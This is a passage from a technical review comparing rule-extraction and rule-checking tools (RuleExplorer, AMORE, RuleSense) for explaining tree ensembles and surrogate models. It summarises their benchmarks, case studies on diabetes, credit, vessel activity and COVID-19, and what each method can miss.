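The anomaly scores are much weaker evidence. RuleExplorer maximises the score used in the benchmark, which the other methods weren't designed to raise. A high average also doesn't always indicate good rules. Node harvest scored higher than RuleExplorer on the wine data, but its rules matched the forest only 52% of the time. The benchmark also doesn't report how many cases the selected rules cover, so it can't show whether RuleExplorer keeps more rare rules than the other methods.

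An average of 0.131 also means most of the displayed rules are ordinary. If ordinary rules scored 0.05 and anomalous ones 0.8, about nine of the 80 would be anomalous.

RuleMatrix filters rules by support, contrary to Li and colleagues' claim that it and similar tools "show all the rules in one view without filtering". Ming and colleagues used this filter even in their diabetes example, where the whole list had only 22 rules. RuleMatrix hides the rules with the least support, while RuleExplorer hides those that add little to fidelity and don't look odd. Li and colleagues didn't test which tool helps readers find more faults.

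The only tests so far are interviews. Li and colleagues interviewed six of the eight experts they had consulted about the design, for 35 to 60 minutes each. The experts found the tool easy to use. The data scientist from the credit-card case liked that, unlike RuleMatrix, it recommends unusual rules by itself. A machine-learning researcher wanted to change a rule's conditions and see how the output changes, and the bank employees who used SuRE had wanted something similar. Selecting the first 80 rules took about a minute for the credit-card model but three to four hours for the share-price model.

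### Searching for rules about one outcome

Readers who care mainly about one outcome can use a program that searches only for rules about that outcome. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2024) call this regional rule extraction and present a program for it, AMORE, in *Enabling Regional Explainability by Automatic and Model-agnostic Rule Extraction*. A region is a set of cases chosen by the model's output, such as all patients for whom it predicts diabetes. An ordinary learner optimizes performance across all patients, which can lead to poor rules for a small group. In the paper's experiments, giving the rare class more weight in a decision tree didn't help.

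AMORE looks for conditions under which the chosen outcome is as frequent as possible. For any range of a feature's values, it calculates

ratio = share of the region's cases in that range / share of all cases in that range.

If 30% of the patients with predicted diabetes have very high blood sugar, compared with 4% of all patients, the ratio is 7.5. AMORE divides each feature into small intervals and starts wherever the ratio peaks above 1. It widens the range until it covers enough cases, then continues only if a neighbouring interval has a higher ratio. It then searches for the next condition among the cases that meet the previous ones, keeping up to three candidates at each step. Because the ranges adapt to the data, AMORE can describe a group with extreme values, which Hierarchical Surrogate Rules can't do with three broad bins.

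The minimum support is a number of training cases. It isn't regional, because it counts every case that meets a rule's conditions, whether or not the model gives that case the chosen output. A rule that applies to only 30 patients still falls below a minimum of 1,000. The advantage is that a rule about predicted diabetes no longer competes with rules about healthy patients.

Chen and colleagues compared the best rule from AMORE with the best one from a decision tree, allowing both the same number of conditions. They chose each by a measure of their own,

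fitness = (covered cases in the region − covered cases outside it) / all cases in the region.

| Outcome to explain | Method | Cases covered | Confidence | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | AMORE | 2,736 | 99.3% | 0.202 |
| | Decision tree | 14,501 | 51.5% | 0.033 |
| Sepsis | AMORE | 2,068 | 86.0% | 0.205 |
| | Decision tree | 2,000 | 84.6% | 0.190 |
| Toxicity, androgen receptor | AMORE | 326 | 80.1% | 0.235 |
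| | Decision tree | 253 | 87.4% | 0.227 |
| Toxicity, aryl hydrocarbon receptor | AMORE | 158 | 89.8% | 0.247 |
| | Decision tree | 184 | 81.0% | 0.223 |
| Handwritten digit 7 | AMORE | 5,340 | 90.0% | 0.682 |
| | Decision tree | 5,518 | 89.1% | 0.687 |
| Normal brain scan | AMORE | 301 | 93.4% | 0.853 |
| | Decision tree | 274 | 93.4% | 0.778 |

On the diabetes task, both methods could use only one condition, and both chose HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months. AMORE set the limit at 6.643 and the tree at 6.349. This small difference separates a rule that is almost always right from one that is right about half the time. On the other five tasks the results are much closer, and the tree did better on one measure in two of them. All these figures come from the training cases, so they may slightly overstate how well both methods perform.

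Even AMORE's diabetes rule, though reliable, leaves out most of the model's diabetes predictions. A fitness of 0.202 implies that the model predicted diabetes for about 13,400 training patients, and the rule covers only 20% of them. The tree's rule covers 56%, but it also covers thousands of patients for whom the model didn't predict diabetes. Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the search on the remaining cases, but the results of these experiments include only the single best rule.

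AMORE can also build a rule around one particular patient. In the published examples, rules for three patients had confidences of 100%, 97% and 89%, with lower confidence where the model predicted a lower probability of diabetes. However, the program widened each rule's ranges until the rule covered at least 1,000 patients, so a rule built around a very unusual patient would mostly describe other people.

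The choice of region matters a great deal for R7. The bank's model approves 4,826 of the 10,000 applicants, and R7's 40 applicants make up only 0.8% of those approvals. A better region would be the 896 applicants for whom the shortened list, without R6 to R8, gives the wrong answer, since R7's applicants make up 4.5% of that group. The model approves 211 of these 896 applicants although the list's default rule rejects them, and R7's applicants make up 19% of those. With a minimum of 40 cases or fewer, AMORE would have a good chance of finding the blank income field. Nobody has tested AMORE on such disagreements, but the change would be simple because the program accepts any set of model outputs as a region.

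### Checking the logic of the rules

All the methods described so far use a frequency or an anomaly score to decide what readers see first. In *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic*, Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan (2026) argue that counting covered cases can hide implausible rules that affect few cases but matter for safety. Their system, RuleSense, counts rules instead. A grid shows how many rules for each outcome use each range of each feature, and the analyst can filter the rules by feature, range or outcome. For instance, an expert can find all rules that classify a ship as anchored without using its speed.

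The program also searches for contradictions and redundancies between pairs of rules, which requires no data. In both cases, one rule's conditions are strictly more general than the other's. The two rules contradict each other if their outcomes differ, and the narrower rule is redundant if their outcomes are the same.

Andrienko and colleagues tried this on a random forest that recognises what fishing vessels are doing. The forest had 100 trees and 9,939 different rules, and it classified 99.33% of 4,798 test cases correctly. They removed 113 contradictory and 311 redundant rules, then looked for rules that made no sense to a shipping expert.

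| Implausible rules | Number found | Effect of removal on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entering or leaving port, without using the distance to port | 144 | None |
| Moving forward, without using speed | 23, of which 2 had implausible limits | None |
| Trawling, at a minimum speed of 9.95 km/h or more | 7 | None |
| Anchoring, with no upper limit on speed | 53 | None reported |
| Entering or leaving port, with no limit on the minimum distance | 353 | One more error |
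| Entering or leaving port, but never within about 0.9 km of it | 53 | None |

These removals left 8,903 rules, which fits the table if they included only the two worst of the 23 forward-movement rules. The forest had lost a tenth of its rules, and its accuracy was again 99.33%. The one additional error may have come from a wrong label, because the vessel was almost 4 km from port.

A minimum support of 1% would have hidden all seven trawling rules from the analyst but left them in the forest. Each rule applied to between two and six cases, at most 0.13% of the data, and most of their predictions were wrong. They turned up in RuleSense because somebody asked about speeds at which vessels don't normally trawl.

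Removing them changed no results, however, probably because other trees outvoted them. Andrienko and colleagues expect a model with sound rules to behave more sensibly on new kinds of input. That's plausible, but the test cases can't confirm it, and the researchers didn't test the forest on unfamiliar data.

The second case study used a forest that predicts COVID-19 levels in 52 Spanish provinces. The forest was right for 91% of 468 test cases, and removing contradictory and redundant rules reduced its rules from 7,173 to 4,097. The aim was to learn about the epidemic rather than to repair the model. Recent infection levels mattered more than how much people travelled. An epidemiologist who examined the results noticed that the model treated each week's infection level as a separate fact and did not capture whether infections were rising or falling. The epidemiologist suggested adding the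 trend and travel between provinces, the latter of which was missing from the data. A reader can find such a fault only by looking at many rules together, because no single rule contains it.

Counting rules can also hide rare ones. One odd rule barely changes the colour of a cell in a grid that summarises thousands of rules. In the COVID-19 study, a program grouped conditions that often occur together, and Andrienko and colleagues dismissed one group as unimportant because it dominated very few rules.

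The clean-up step would also cause trouble in a rule list, because the default rule has no conditions and is therefore more general than every other rule. RuleSense would report R7 as contradicting the default, although R7 is just an exception to it. It would report R6 as redundant because R6 and the default both reject, and an analyst who removed redundant rules before reading them would never see the postcode. The developers don't recommend automatic removal, and say that an expert should remove rules only when test data are available to check the effect.

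They conducted both case studies themselves and then asked five experts for their opinions. Four machine-learning specialists studied illustrated slides and answered questions, one of them in a three-hour interview. The fifth expert, the epidemiologist, was also shown slides, in a 90-minute session. The experts therefore judged the method and its results more than their own success in using the tool.

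The specialists were mostly positive. One called the grid an "early warning system" for models that rely on the wrong range of values, and another said that surprising flaws would make them hesitate to use even a very accurate model. They disagreed about contradictions. One saw them as a sign of biased data, while others expected them in any forest, because each tree learns from a different sample. One specialist objected that RuleSense examines each rule separately, although a forest's prediction comes from the combined vote of its trees, and warned that removing redundant rules could change that vote.

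The most serious limitation is that the process is labour-intensive, as Andrienko and colleagues report. The epidemiologist also needed their help to interpret the more advanced displays. A bank or hospital would need someone who understands both the subject and the tool, or two people who can work together.

### What the methods need and what they can still miss

| Method | Needs | Main cost | Can still miss |
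|---|---|---|---|
| Separate minimum supports | Data, and a minimum for each condition | Deciding which conditions deserve a low minimum | Rare combinations of common values |
| Rules with exceptions | The full rule list | A long display if there are many exceptions | Rules with the same label as the general rule, such as R6 |
| RuleExplorer | The model's rules and the training cases | Up to four hours of computing, then expert review | Rare rules that resemble their neighbours |
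| AMORE | Data and the model's outputs | Choosing the right region | Groups below the minimum support, and everything outside the region |
| RuleSense | The rules, plus test data before removing any | A great deal of expert time | Faults that look plausible, and effects of the trees' combined vote |

An outside auditor with only a record of past decisions could use separate minimum supports or AMORE's basic search, since both work from recorded cases and outputs. RuleSense suits an auditor who has the rules but isn't allowed to see the data, for example because they are medical records.

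The methods also differ in whether they can reveal behaviour that appears in no data. A decision tree assigns every possible input to a leaf, including inputs unlike any training case, so a forest's rules describe what each tree would do with such inputs. For example, any of the 53 anchoring rules without a speed limit could class a fast-moving ship as anchored if its other conditions held, even if no such ship appears in the records. An expert who reads the rules can notice the missing limit, but measuring accuracy on past data can't reveal it.

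A neural network has no such rules to read. If none of the cases used to fit its surrogate triggers an unusual behaviour, RuleExplorer has no rule for that behaviour to rank and RuleSense has none to check. One of the specialists warned that even for forests, RuleSense does little to reveal "unknown unknowns", meaning the model's behaviour on outliers that the rules' logic doesn't anticipate. To find those, somebody has to think of the unusual input and run the model on it.
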